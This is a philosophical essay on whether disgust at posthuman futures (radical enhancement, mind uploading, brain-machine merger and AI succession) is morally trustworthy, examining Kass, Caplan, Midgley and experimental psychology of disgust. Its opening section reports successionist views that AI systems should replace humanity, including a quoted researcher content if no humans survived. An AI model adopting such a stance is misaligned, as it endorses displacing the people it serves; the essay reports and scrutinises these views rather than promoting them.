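# Whether disgust at posthuman and machine successors carries moral wisdom

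## The feared futures and the feeling they provoke

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities or form differ so much from those of people today that the word "human" no longer clearly fits. None exists, but for several decades engineers and philosophers have described how such beings might come about, some of them hopefully. Many people who hear these descriptions recoil. Some writers think this reaction is a kind of moral perception, in which people sense that something valuable is about to be lost before they can say what it is. Others think it is a reflex that evolved to keep people away from rot and disease, and is no better a moral guide to the distant future than a dislike of spiders.

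### Four futures

Chislenko, More and colleagues (1999), in *What is Transhumanism?*, give three ways a posthuman could come into being: as a wholly artificial intelligence, as a human mind moved onto a computer, or through many smaller changes to a biological human that add up to a profound one. They warn that the word "posthuman" does not imply that ordinary humans have died out. They count brain implants among the smaller changes, but wiring a brain to a machine, unlike improving genes, raises the question of whose thoughts the person is then thinking. It is easier to treat implants and genetic changes separately, which makes four futures.

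Radical biological enhancement leaves people made of flesh but changes what the flesh can do. In *After Life*, Hans Moravec (1989), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines engineers designing successive generations of humans as they now design aeroplanes, with mathematics, simulation and experiment, until people have better brains and a metabolism that lets them live comfortably in space. Parents might then choose the bones and memory of a child who lives in orbit. It is unclear where enhancement becomes radical. Chislenko and colleagues include coffee among the enhancements already in use. At the far end, they suppose that simply living on in good health indefinitely, while accumulating memories and skills, would be enough to make anyone posthuman.

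Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to another medium, such as a computer. In Moravec's account, a robot surgeon performs the transfer while the patient is awake, with only her skull numbed. The surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the brain. Microscopic instruments in the hand scan the first few millimetres and record the pulses that pass between neurons. The surgeon then writes a program that imitates this layer and tunes it until its output matches the tissue's almost perfectly. The patient is given a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the living layer and feed the program's signals to the surrounding tissue, so that a small part of her nervous system is running on the computer. She can press and release the button repeatedly, and should notice no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the switch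 permanent. The layer still reacts to its inputs, but its output no longer has any effect, so the surgeon cuts it away and removes the cells by suction. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and the process repeats until the skull is empty. Throughout, the patient never loses consciousness or even her train of thought. When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness and quiet, she opens her eyes in a new body.

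In the 1989 version of the scene, the surgeon works layer by layer. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec has the surgeon take clumps of about 100 neurons, with tiny relays at the edges that switch between clump and simulation. *What is Transhumanism?* contains the version that most readers have probably met, in which the surgeon works one neuron at a time. In each version, no single step looks large enough to kill the patient, so it is hard to name the moment at which she died. This doesn't prove that she survived, since many things end gradually. Moravec has a separate reason for thinking that she does survive, which he calls pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in her head and body. If the process continues, so does she, and "the rest is mere jelly." He calls the rival view body identity. If that view is right, the operation slowly kills the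 patient and then makes a lookalike.

Merger is the joining of human brains and machines so closely that the result acts as one mind. People have come to use the word much more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that merging might mean electrodes in the brain or merely a very close friendship with a chatbot. *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile commentary in Truthdig, quotes the post. A friendship leaves two separate minds, so it doesn't fit the definition. Moravec gives a better example, in which a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, and runs a cable from both ends to an external computer. Surgeons have cut these fibres in some patients to treat epilepsy, with surprisingly few obvious effects. At first the computer only monitors the signals and passes them along. It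 learns to predict what each half will send, and after a while it adds messages of its own, which the person experiences as part of her thinking. As the brain fails with age, the computer takes over the lost functions, until the whole mind is in the machine. A merger can therefore turn into an upload gradually, without any single moment when the change happens.

In AI succession, AI systems replace humanity as the main bearers of intelligence and power. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an attack on the idea, quotes Moravec's description of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In the essay's account, some humans may survive on something like a reservation, where the machines treat them as grown children treat old parents. Succession requires only that humans lose their influence over what happens, which could occur without war or extinction.

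This last future differs from the other three because a successor AI may have no tie of descent or identity to any human. An enhanced child is somebody's descendant, and an upload or a merged mind at least claims to be a person who used to be human.

### Two camps, and a newer view

The people who argue over the first three futures mostly fall into two groups, and Bostrom (2005) gives a usable description of both in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. Transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond present human limits. They want enhancement to be widely available, and they want adults to decide what to do with their own bodies and, normally, which reproductive technologies to use. In another essay Bostrom writes that they see human nature as "a work-in-progress". Bioconservatives oppose using technology to change human nature radically. Bostrom lists among them Leon Kass, a physician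 and biochemist by training, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. They worry that enhancement would dehumanise people, or erode something valuable about being human that is hard to describe or include in a cost-benefit analysis, and they often ask for broad bans. Bostrom takes the transhumanist side and helped draw up Baily, Sandberg and colleagues' *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998). He concedes that his division of the field is crude, and many people who have never heard either term would want a longer life but refuse to be uploaded.

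Some people in AI go further than most transhumanists and now openly favour succession. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 on building an AI good enough to deserve humanity's place. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the audience, though this doesn't mean they agreed with the idea. One researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he would be content if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

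People who hold that AI succession would be good, or that nobody should resist it, are usually called successionists. Others expect AI to take over but don't favor it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who foresees permanent rule by a benevolent AI but adds, "It's not my preferred outcome". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group of people who reject replacement by AI but want posthumans to take over from biological humans, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres is a fierce critic of the whole movement, and the size of that group is open to argument. The distinction is still useful, because a person could easily find one of these prospects repellent and the other merely odd.

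### Disgust and its neighbours

"Recoil" and "repellent" are vague words, and their vagueness harms this debate. Philosophers use such words no more carefully than anyone else. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998), which argues that repugnance at human cloning can be wise, uses "repugnance", "revulsion" and "horror" for what seems to be a single feeling. The debate involves several feelings, and a single upload can provoke all of them.

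Suppose that Moravec's patient is a retired schoolteacher, and that a week after the operation she telephones her son.

He has watched the recording of the surgery, and his stomach turned when the tissue went up the tube. He does not want to touch the new body. He feels disgust, the revulsion and urge to avoid contact that things like rot and bodily waste typically provoke.

He is also afraid. Moravec expects that an upload could speed itself up a thousandfold and run in several copies at once, and the son wonders what somebody like that could do to his savings or his country. Because fear is about danger, his would shrink if he had good reason to think his mother harmless, but no assurance about her intentions would remove his disgust.

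At three in the morning he thinks instead that his mother died on that table, awake, a few millimetres at a time, and that a program is now using her name. He feels horror, the feeling that something terrible has been done. It depends on a belief about what happened to her and has little to do with mess or danger to himself. It would go away if he came to accept pattern identity.

A man hears a voice on the telephone that sounds like a woman he knows and laughs where she always laughed. He keeps listening for a flaw but cannot tell whether anyone is there, and the hair rises on his arms. This kind of eeriness comes from not knowing what one is dealing with, so a plainly mechanical voice would not produce it.

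His sister feels none of this. She thinks the law should forbid uploading until somebody has worked out what happens when a person has copies. Chislenko and colleagues raise the same difficulty, asking which copy owns the property and which is married to the spouse. Her disapproval is considered. She can hold it while in a good mood, and she would give it up if someone drafted an adequate statute.

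Repugnance is a felt moral rejection of a practice or a prospect. The son finds the upload repugnant because he says that what they did to her was wrong and also feels it. His repugnance may contain disgust, horror, fear and unease in any proportion. His sister's view is moral, but it isn't repugnance because she doesn't feel it in this way. Nausea alone isn't repugnance either, since medical students feel it at ordinary operations without concluding that surgery is wrong.

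### Why the difference matters

Much of the scientific evidence that critics bring against repugnance concerns what disgust evolved to do, how readily it attaches to harmless things, and which people feel it most. Even if all of it is sound, it counts against repugnance only to the extent that the repugnance consists of disgust. If the son rejects the upload mostly out of disgust, the evidence discredits most of his reaction. But it hardly applies if he is mostly feeling horror at his mother's death, and critics will then have to argue about whether she died.

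If superintelligent machines would be dangerous, that is a good reason to fear them, but it doesn't show that disgust at uploads is wise.

Moravec unintentionally provides a way to tell some of these feelings apart. His surgery is gory, and a reader who shudders at it may be reacting to the open skull. He therefore offers other methods "for the squeamish". A machine could scan the brain all at once, without surgery, and build the new person from the scan. Or the customer could wear a computer like a pair of glasses for most of her life while it learns to imitate her, and have it take over in a mechanical body when she dies. If a reader's revulsion disappears when the gore does, it was mostly disgust at the operation and had little to do with uploading. If it stays, or gets worse because the result now looks even more like a mere copy, it had another cause. This thought experiment doesn't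 show what people in general feel, but it suggests that a survey describing only the surgical method would not separate disgust at the operation from disgust at uploading.

AI succession is an even clearer example. The future described in the New Atlantis essay involves no blood or bodily waste, and nobody has to touch anything. People who find it repugnant are either feeling disgust at something very unlike its usual triggers or feeling something other than disgust.

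A claim about where a feeling comes from can also mislead. A debunking argument dismisses a belief or feeling as evidence because of what causes it. Moravec uses one against the fear of death. He says that a person with a recent backup may still panic at the prospect of dying, but that the panic is "an evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past", like a fear of flying in an age of safe airliners. He may be right, but accident statistics show independently that the fear of flying is out of proportion, and no comparable evidence shows that a person survives in her backup. If body identity is true, the panic is accurate even if evolution produced it. Moravec's argument therefore needs pattern identity as a premise, and the evolutionary explanation cannot establish it.

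### Three questions

Vox's reporter writes that the average person would probably find the successionists' answers repugnant. That is a reasonable guess, but finding out whether revulsion is widespread requires asking people about each of the four futures separately, since someone who is untroubled by enhancement may be appalled by an upload. It also matters who is repelled, because a feeling that nearly everybody shares calls for a different explanation from one confined to people who are easily disgusted, to the religious, or to those who have never thought about the matter.

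The feeling could come from disgust at violated bodies, eeriness at machines that seem to have minds, fear of losing out to stronger beings, or horror at what amounts to death. It may also merely express moral convictions that people already held. These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, disgust should be strongest in people who are easily disgusted by other things, while fear should rise with people's estimates of the danger.

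Everyone could share the revulsion, and psychologists could explain it completely, without anyone learning whether a person would survive being uploaded or whether a world run by machines would be worse than this one. Judging these futures by the feeling requires assuming that it tends to occur where something really is wrong. Those who trust repugnance have to defend that assumption for situations no human being has ever been in. Showing that the feeling is unreliable would not show that what it condemns is harmless, so those who dismiss it also need a further argument.

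## Kass's argument that repugnance can be wise

The best-known defence of that assumption is Kass's *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a response to the prospect of human cloning. Early in 1997 the world learned that Ian Wilmut and his colleagues had grown a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe, and President Clinton gave a national commission ninety days to report on the ethics of cloning people. Kass testified before the commission in March and published an earlier version of the essay in *The New Republic* in June. He wanted a legal ban on human cloning, international if possible, but his central claim is about repugnance in general.

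Kass starts with the words he heard people use about cloning: offensive, grotesque, revolting. He writes that believers and atheists used them, as did scientists, including Wilmut, who said he would find it offensive to clone a human being. Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them, but he thinks revulsion sometimes deserves trust anyway. His writing is more like a sermon than a proof, but it contains seven claims.

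1. People are right to feel horror at certain acts, such as incest between father and daughter, even though nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror.
2. Their failure to justify the horror fully is no reason to distrust it.
3. So in "crucial cases" repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate.
4. Human cloning is a crucial case. It repels people because they sense a violation of things they rightfully hold dear, and not because it is strange or new.
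5. General horror and revulsion are prima facie evidence of a violation, which means evidence that stands until someone rebuts it.
6. The whole burden of argument therefore falls on those who want to dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.
7. Reason can put part of the wisdom into words, and that part also counts against cloning.

Someone can consistently deny that revulsion is an argument and still treat it as evidence. People who smell gas, for example, are right to open a window before they have found the leak. Whether repugnance is a similar warning depends on how often people feel it when nothing is wrong.

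Kass (2001) put the case more cautiously to a House subcommittee in *The Ethics of Cloning*, writing of "some crucial cases" and leaving out the claims about prima facie evidence and the burden of argument. This was probably not a retraction, since he explained that his emphasis was now practical, but the shorter version is easier to defend.

### The company cloning keeps

Kass's list of horrors includes father-daughter incest, even with consent, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He asks whether anyone can give an argument fully adequate to them. For rape and murder, it seems that we can. A murderer takes from his victim, against her will, everything she had left to live for. That explains why murder is wrong without making the reader feel horror, just as one can explain why burns are bad without causing pain. Kass is mistaken if he means that reasons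 cannot establish that murder is wrong. He may mean only that they fail to convey the force of the horror, which is true, but nothing follows from this about cases where the reasons are missing.

Incest is a stronger example for Kass. He remarks that people are suspicious of anyone who explains its enormity by the genetic risks of inbreeding alone. They are right to be, since few people think a vasectomy would make it acceptable. A better argument is that a father has had power over his daughter since she was born, and it is hard to see how her consent could ever be free of it. This argument covers adult daughters and explains why sterility makes no difference. The repugnance may therefore reflect an argument that people had not yet made carefully, rather than wisdom beyond argument.

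Some horror might remain even then. *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) describes experiments in which people read about consensual incest between siblings that harmed no one. The participants still called it wrong after learning that none of their reasons applied, and admitted they could not say why. Kass could call the remaining reaction wisdom and a critic could call it habit, since the participants' inability to explain it fits both views.

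Mutilating a corpse is the most awkward item on Kass's list, particularly because he trained as a physician. Anatomy students cut up corpses every year, a practice that once horrified people. Those who came to allow it had thought about what the dead can feel and what the living might learn. Cutting up a body for fun still horrifies almost everyone. People needed reasoning to distinguish the two, because the first reaction to both is much the same.

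Kass chose his examples knowing the verdict on each. They can show that repugnance is sometimes right, and that people often reach the right verdict faster through it than through argument. But they do not indicate how often repugnance is right when the verdict is still unsettled, as it was for cloning.

### What makes a case crucial

Kass offers a rough criterion for recognizing the crucial cases, in which repugnance is wise: people are reacting to a violation of what they rightfully hold dear rather than to mere strangeness. But we can apply it only if we already know what they rightfully hold dear. A white family in 1950s Virginia that recoiled from a black son-in-law also felt that someone had violated something precious. They were wrong to think they rightfully held it dear, and they could not have learned this from the feeling.

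McConnell and Kennett find the same gap by comparing cloning with surgery. Kass has written elsewhere that surgeons overcome repugnance at violating the body's wholeness in order to save the body from something worse. So he lets reason overrule repugnance in surgery but not in cloning, and he needs to explain the difference. They doubt that wise repugnance feels different from the shock of the new, and people certainly draw the line in different places. They note that Kass himself objects to licking ice cream in public. He presumably wouldn't count that as a crucial case, but he would need something besides the feeling to rule it out.

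Kass might instead look for outward signs that a repugnance is wise. One is how widely it is shared, and he does appeal to this when he says that all sorts of people recoil from cloning. But in 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the militant suffragettes' use of force was "little short of nauseating and disgusting", and McConnell and Kennett point out that many people shared his repugnance at women who fought for the vote. Majorities have also recoiled from interracial marriage.

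Durability is another possible mark of wise repugnance, but Kass cannot use it to rule out reactions to mere novelty. Those reactions ought to wear off, but he thinks that wise repugnance does too. He quotes Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who says that man "gets used to everything". Every repugnance would therefore pass the test, because lasting would count in its favour and fading would be put down to people growing coarse.

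### Repugnances that people gave up

The economist Bryan Caplan, who himself believes that ethics should start from intuitions about simple cases, answered Kass in a 2009 post on Econlib. He objects that repugnance is "habitually unreliable", not merely that it is sometimes wrong. He lists things that people once found repugnant and now benefit from accepting, including vaccination, dissection, religious toleration, Caesarean sections, interracial marriage, male nurses, colonoscopies, Indian food and paying for parking.

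Caplan's list is partly a joke. Queasiness about a colonoscopy or an unfamiliar curry is not a moral judgment, so it isn't repugnance in the relevant sense. The serious entries are religious toleration, interracial marriage and dissection, and votes for women could be added. These examples weaken Kass's argument. Opponents of interracial marriage and women's suffrage believed they were defending the natural order of sex and family, which is where Kass most wants people to trust their repugnance. But the list doesn't show how often repugnance is mistaken, because a critic of Caplan could also compile a list of repugnances that people were right to keep, and neither list would show which kind was typical.

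Caplan also says people should discount their repugnance at something when it is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, when other people are encouraging the reaction, or when people easily get used to it. He thinks human cloning meets all four conditions. The condition about bodies is the best, because it identifies an obvious cause of disgust that has nothing to do with right and wrong. The others are weaker. Any new kind of atrocity is unfamiliar at first, and good parents encourage their children's revulsion at cruelty.

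Kass fears that people will get used to what once repelled them. In 2001 he wrote that the tone of public discussion about cloning had moved in four years from "Yuck" through "Oh?" and "Gee whiz" to "Why not?". He opened that essay with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about people so engineered and entertained that they no longer notice what they have lost. If a change damages people's ability to see what is missing, their contentment afterwards is no evidence that the change was good. This reasoning is sound. Whole societies got used to slavery, for example, even though it was wrong.

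Caplan and Kass both expect that people would get used to clones, but they disagree about what this would prove. The closest thing to a test is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Caplan says that the procedure sounds repugnant when described, but that seeing happy parents hold their baby shows the first reaction was foolish. Kass thinks IVF began to turn procreation into manufacture. He also recalls that opponents of artificial insemination and IVF with donor sperm had warned that the principles used to defend these practices would one day be used to defend cloning. Defenders of the practices denied this, but a few years later defenders of cloning argued that it was no great departure, since society already allowed assisted reproduction. Kass concludes that the critics were right about the slippery slope.

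He is right that some bioethicists slid down this slope, but most of the public did not. McConnell and Kennett cite Gallup figures in which opposition to human cloning fell only from about 90 to 80 per cent in the fifteen years to 2015, although IVF had by then become ordinary. People could evidently accept IVF and still reject cloning. This proves little against Caplan, since there were no human clones for people to get used to. The case for IVF rests on the children and on the parents who badly wanted them, not on familiarity, which only gave people time to see this. So acceptance is weak evidence of either progress or coarsening. Telling them apart means finding out what happened to the people affected and what they lost, which takes the kind of reasoning that Kass hoped repugnance could do without.

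### Who has to argue

Kass places the burden of argument "entirely" on people who call widespread repugnance mere timidity or superstition. This is fair if taken narrowly, since anyone who says that a feeling is nothing but superstition has made a claim about its causes and ought to support it. But Kass wants a ban, which requires a wider rule that whoever would permit a practice must first prove it acceptable. The narrow rule does not imply the wider one, because a person can think cloning permissible without having any theory of why other people recoil from it.

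In 1912 the wide rule would have required the suffragists to give arguments while letting their opponents rely on repugnance. The suffragists did argue, and they won, so the rule would not have blocked the reform forever, but it would have excused Helmsley from giving reasons in the meantime. McConnell and Kennett object on similar grounds that a humble person may ask opponents for their reasons but cannot refuse to give her own. General horror could also count as evidence without being strong enough to shift the entire burden of proof. Its strength depends on how often practices that turn out to be harmless provoke the same horror, which Kass does not discuss.

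Kass also gives reasons for opposing cloning, because he believes that reason can express part of the wisdom in repugnance. He argues that attempts at cloning would be experiments on a child who could not consent, and that the child would grow up in the shadow of someone who had already lived with the same genes. He adds that cloning turns begetting into making and parents into despots. The objection about experiments was powerful in 1997, when Wilmut's team had transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, but it would weaken if cloning became safe.

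Kass's argument about identity is cleverer. Experts had been reassuring the public that a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson, while supporters of cloning insisted that nobody should clone an adult without that person's consent. Kass asks what Gibson would have to complain about if his genes have nothing to do with who he is. One possible answer is that a man may object to strangers making a child from his skin cells without thinking the child would be him. Still, Kass is making an ordinary argument here. It is better than Caplan's retort that Kass would hardly tell a clone he should never have existed, since people condemn rape without saying that to a child conceived by it.

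Kass's success at giving reasons against cloning makes repugnance look either unnecessary or impossible to check. His good reasons would count against cloning even if nobody felt repugnance. When his reasons fail, he can still appeal to the part of repugnance's wisdom that reason cannot express, which critics have no way to examine.

### Midgley and the "yuk factor"

In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity*, the British philosopher Mary Midgley (2000) gives a more promising account of what repugnance is for. She argues that people rely partly on their emotions to find their way in the world. A gut sense that something is repugnant sometimes rests on legitimate objections, which people can in time spell out, weigh, and then endorse or reject. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the reaction at the outset as mere feeling. On this view, repugnance is useful even where good reasons exist, because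 it often leads people to look for them.

Midgley thinks that setting reason against feeling misdescribes both. Feelings contain thoughts, often half-formed ones, and people look for reasons because something has already struck them as wrong. She thinks someone who took only a theoretical interest in slavery and torture, and felt no outrage, would have missed the point of morality. She admits that disgust can come from chance associations, unfamiliarity, or a physical aversion such as a horror of cats. But when people call a practice unnatural, others can usually work out what they mean and argue with it. Her example is contraception, which does interfere with a central part of human life, and people can weigh that interference against its benefits.

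She also gives a historical example to set beside Caplan's list. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne and a few others began to express disgust at judicial torture and cruel punishments, which most people then considered normal. Others listened because the feeling was so strong, and gradually came to agree. In this case repugnance came before argument and supported reform. The example also helps correct Kass's account, because nearly all of his examples involve new practices that threaten old boundaries.

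Midgley suspects that people appalled by biotechnology are usually reacting to the scale and speed of the enterprise, the money behind it, and a new picture of living things in which species are not real divisions and engineers may move any trait anywhere, rather than to one particular project. Gonzalez-Arnal attacks the link between disgust and unnaturalness, arguing that chimeras, creatures that mix material from different species, are not unnatural according to current evolutionary biology, and that the "yuk" they provoke should not count in moral evaluation of the technology. If she is right about the biology, one thought behind the disgust, that chimeras are unnatural, is false. But testing the thoughts behind the feeling is roughly what Midgley recommends, and the objection to commercial haste would stand even if species boundaries meant nothing.

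Kaebnick (2008), in *Reasons of the heart*, makes a similar argument about human enhancement, where people often deride worries as emotional and therefore irrational. He replies that emotion and reason are both essential to every moral judgment. Kass would agree, but he accepts repugnance as correct unless someone can show that it is wrong, whereas Midgley treats it as the start of an inquiry that may end by rejecting it.

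### Intuitions with and without training

McConnell and Kennett grant that feelings can be wiser than deliberation. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, and can think of no reason against it, but his compassion stops him. They also discuss Emily, a chemistry doctoral student invented by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Emily is sure she should finish her degree, but she feels restless and miserable and leaves, thinking herself lazy. Later she realises that the work never suited her and that her misery was a response to this.

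They then give Emily a different future. Years later she discovers that her restlessness came from stereotypes about women in science, which she had absorbed and now rejects, and she regrets leaving. Both Emilys felt exactly the same when they quit, so Emily could not have known from the feeling which of them she was.

McConnell and Kennett argue that a wise person has intuitions trained by experience and reflection. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. A shark's instincts usually lead it to food, but it keeps taking bait from hooks because it cannot ask whether its instincts suit the situation. A trainee surgeon can ask this about her disgust, which she has to discount at each operation until she eventually stops feeling it. McConnell and Kennett argue that research on what people ordinarily mean by wisdom supports their view, because it finds that wise people justify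 their judgments, expect to be wrong sometimes, and consider the views of people who disagree. Nobody has trained intuitions about a new technology, so repugnance may be a good reason to proceed with caution, but it cannot settle the debate.

Kass could reply that torturers get used to their work as surgeons do, and that the change may feel much the same from the inside. McConnell and Kennett therefore need some way to tell training from hardening, and the obvious one is feedback. The surgeon's patients recover, and if they didn't, she would have reason to take her first reaction seriously again. The torturer learns nothing comparable from his victims that would justify his calm. The argument that repugnance at a new technology is untrained would also apply to excitement about it.

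### From clones to uploads

By 2001 Kass was objecting to more than cloning. In his testimony he treats it as the gateway to a "post-human" future, in which he includes computer chips in human brains as well as genetic redesign, and he declares that "No friend of humanity cheers" for it. Some of his argument also applies to that future. His claim that people can be right to recoil before they can fully say why does not depend on cloning, and the problem of recognising a crucial case arises wherever the claim is applied.

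Kass's claims about prima facie evidence and the burden of argument depend on the horror being widespread. He could cite opinion polls on cloning, but someone has to ask people about uploading, merger and AI succession, and their answers may differ among the three.

The claim that people are sensing a real violation also needs new support. Most of what Kass thinks cloning violates concerns parents and children, and it applies almost unchanged to parents who redesign a child's genes. But a woman who uploads her own mind designs no one and confuses no one's parentage, at least until she makes copies. Kass could still appeal to his view that human beings are embodied, rather than intellects imprisoned in bodies. An upload departs from this much further than a clone, who would be born with a body like any other baby. He would still have to explain what the woman loses besides her body. His argument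 is harder to apply to AI succession. Kass thinks that having children means accepting one's own replacement, so he could object to people manufacturing their successors, but not to replacement itself.

Kass's worry about experiments applies here in a different form. He argued that nobody could ethically find out whether human cloning works, because the first attempts would put a child at risk without the child's consent. The schoolteacher is an adult and can consent, but her outcome would be harder to check. Doctors could examine a cloned child to see whether she was healthy. If the schoolteacher died on the operating table, the program that replaced her would still report that everything had gone well. Without the kind of feedback that trains a surgeon, the remedy that McConnell and Kennett recommend may not be available. Her son's horror might fade after ten years of telephone calls, but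 he could not know whether he had learned something or merely got used to the situation.

Merger raises a different problem, because someone who recoils from the finished result may feel nothing at any of the steps. Kass chose to fight over cloning partly because it is a discrete technology with known practitioners, which a legislature can forbid. He complained that most of the powers leading to a post-human world arrive one at a time, each looking like a way to prevent or treat illness. Moravec's gradual merger could happen this way if it began as a treatment for a damaged brain. A patient or legislature might then have to decide on each step without any general horror to shift the burden of argument.

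## What disgust is and whether it shapes moral judgment

Kass believes that repugnance can detect a wrong. Whether he is right depends partly on what disgust is and how it affects people's judgments. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of what disgust is for, and since 2005 they have run dozens of experiments on whether feeling it makes people condemn others more harshly.

### From bitter food to bad people

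The psychologist Paul Rozin argues that disgust developed from distaste. Babies gape at bitter tastes from birth, and rats do something similar, so distaste probably evolved to get poison out of the mouth. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) summarises his theory of how humans later extended this response. Core disgust is revulsion at the thought of taking something offensive into the body, such as faeces, insects or rotting meat. Rozin adds triggers such as corpses, gore and some kinds of sex, which he thinks disgust people by reminding them that they are animals and will die like animals. In the last stage, people also become disgusted by those who act immorally.

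If Rozin is right that reminders of our animal nature disgust us, Moravec's operation should disgust people because it opens a skull, but the upload should disgust them less than her old body did, since she no longer bleeds or decays. Someone who finds her more repellent than the schoolteacher she replaced is probably feeling something this part of the theory doesn't cover.

Rozin and his colleagues also described two rules that disgust seems to follow. Under the rule of contagion, brief contact leaves a lasting taint. People refuse juice that a dead cockroach has touched, even when they know the cockroach was sterilised. In the most famous example, people do not want to wear Hitler's sweater even after it has been washed, though they don't believe it carries a disease. Under the rule of similarity, people treat a thing that looks disgusting as if it were, so they hesitate to eat fudge shaped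 like dog faeces. Disgust can therefore persist when people know its object is harmless, which is a problem for using it to detect harm.

Other psychologists think that disgust began as a defence against infection rather than poison. Joshua Tybur and his colleagues hold that it later evolved to steer people away from unsuitable sexual partners and to coordinate the punishment of those who break a group's rules. Their Three Domain Disgust Scale asks people to rate how disgusting they find various things, from 0 to 6. The pathogen items include "stepping on dog poop", the sexual items "hearing two strangers having sex", and the moral items "deceiving a friend". The first two examples plausibly measure disgust, but a person who gives "deceiving a friend" a 6 may only mean that it is very bad.

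### Is moral disgust really disgust?

In *You Disgust Me. Or Do You?*, Fileva (2020) imagines a man, Paul, who steals the money his parents left for his newborn baby and spends it on gambling and drink. A relative tells him, "You disgust me." The relative may feel roughly what he would feel if he found mould on his bread. Or he may be angry and speaking figuratively, like someone who says that a man reeks of infidelity.

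Those who take him literally point to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Unfair offers activate the muscle that raises the upper lip, as bad tastes do. They also activate the anterior insula, a brain region involved in taste and disgust. In other experiments, people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift.

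Sceptics answer that a disgusted face may be a deliberate signal. In one study that Fileva describes, students smelled pleasant, unpleasant and neutral odours while a hidden camera filmed them. Observers watching the recordings guessed the kind of odour correctly only 37 per cent of the time, close to chance. When the students knew about the camera and posed, the figure rose to 76 per cent. The anterior insula also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so activity there can't establish that someone feels disgust. The word completions may show only that people use "revolting" for things that anger them. The choice of a cleaning product is harder to explain as a figure of speech, but it is weak evidence that people feel disgust itself.

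*On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, a 2015 paper, reports a more direct test. Judgments of immorality were most closely linked to anger, and only modestly to disgust once the researchers controlled for anger. In a second study, people attributed disgust mainly to events that might expose someone to germs, including good deeds such as a nurse changing an old man's soiled sheets. When the researchers separated immorality from germs, the link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared. The studies used only a few written scenarios, but they suggest that most everyday talk of moral disgust reflects anger, concern about germs, or both.

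Fileva thinks that real nausea can also have a moral cause. After the murderer Robert Harris shot a teenager, he ate the boy's hamburger and offered his own brother the apple turnover, and the brother vomited. But she calls this physical disgust. By moral disgust she means a distinct emotion that resembles physical disgust but is directed at a wrong, as a physicist's delight in an elegant theory resembles delight in a painting. Moral disgust tends to fade when people stop judging something to be wrong, whereas someone who stops believing that homosexuality is wrong may still feel queasy when he sees two men kiss, which suggests that his disgust was physical all along.

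Fileva concludes that moral disgust, like other moral emotions, deserves some authority but can be mistaken. This gives Kass's argument less support than it needs, because if moral disgust already contains the judgment that something is wrong, it can't be independent evidence for that judgment. Physical disgust could be independent evidence, but it is unreliable, since people also feel it toward harmless things such as clean sweaters.

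### Making people feel sick

Even if moral disgust is often a figure of speech, physical disgust might still make people condemn a wrong more harshly, or condemn something they would otherwise have accepted. People who feel more disgust at an act often condemn it more, but the condemnation may be causing the disgust. Experimenters therefore try to produce incidental disgust, which comes from a source unrelated to the act.

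In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about moral violations and rated the acts as more wrong when the story contained the word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues sprayed a foul smell in the room, seated people at a filthy desk, had them write about a disgusting experience, or showed them the scene in *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a toilet for his drugs. The smell seemed to make moral judgments harsher, and the other three methods seemed to do so only in people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In a pilot study, people who had put their arms into something gooey judged no more harshly than anyone else.

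Landy and Goodwin collected every study of incidental disgust they could find, published or not, for a total of 51 studies with 5,102 participants. Fifty of these tested whether disgust makes judgments harsher, and on average it did, by 0.11 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers who found no effect tended not to publish. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published figure for studies that seemed to be missing, it fell to −0.01, or essentially no effect.

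Landy and Goodwin regard even an effect of 0.11 as an upper bound, because feelings other than disgust could contribute to it. Someone who has to work at a greasy desk, for example, may be annoyed with the experimenter, and the annoyance rather than the disgust could make her judge others harshly. The effect was somewhat larger, at 0.21, in thirteen studies that asked about acts that are not normally moral matters. But it was again much weaker in the unpublished studies, and Landy and Goodwin treat this result as preliminary.

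*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) tested a possible defence of the effect, that it appears only in certain people. Its two studies, with 1,412 participants in total, found that disgust did not directly make judgments more severe. They also found that its effect did not depend on how sensitive people were to their bodily states, which had seemed to matter in Schnall's experiments.

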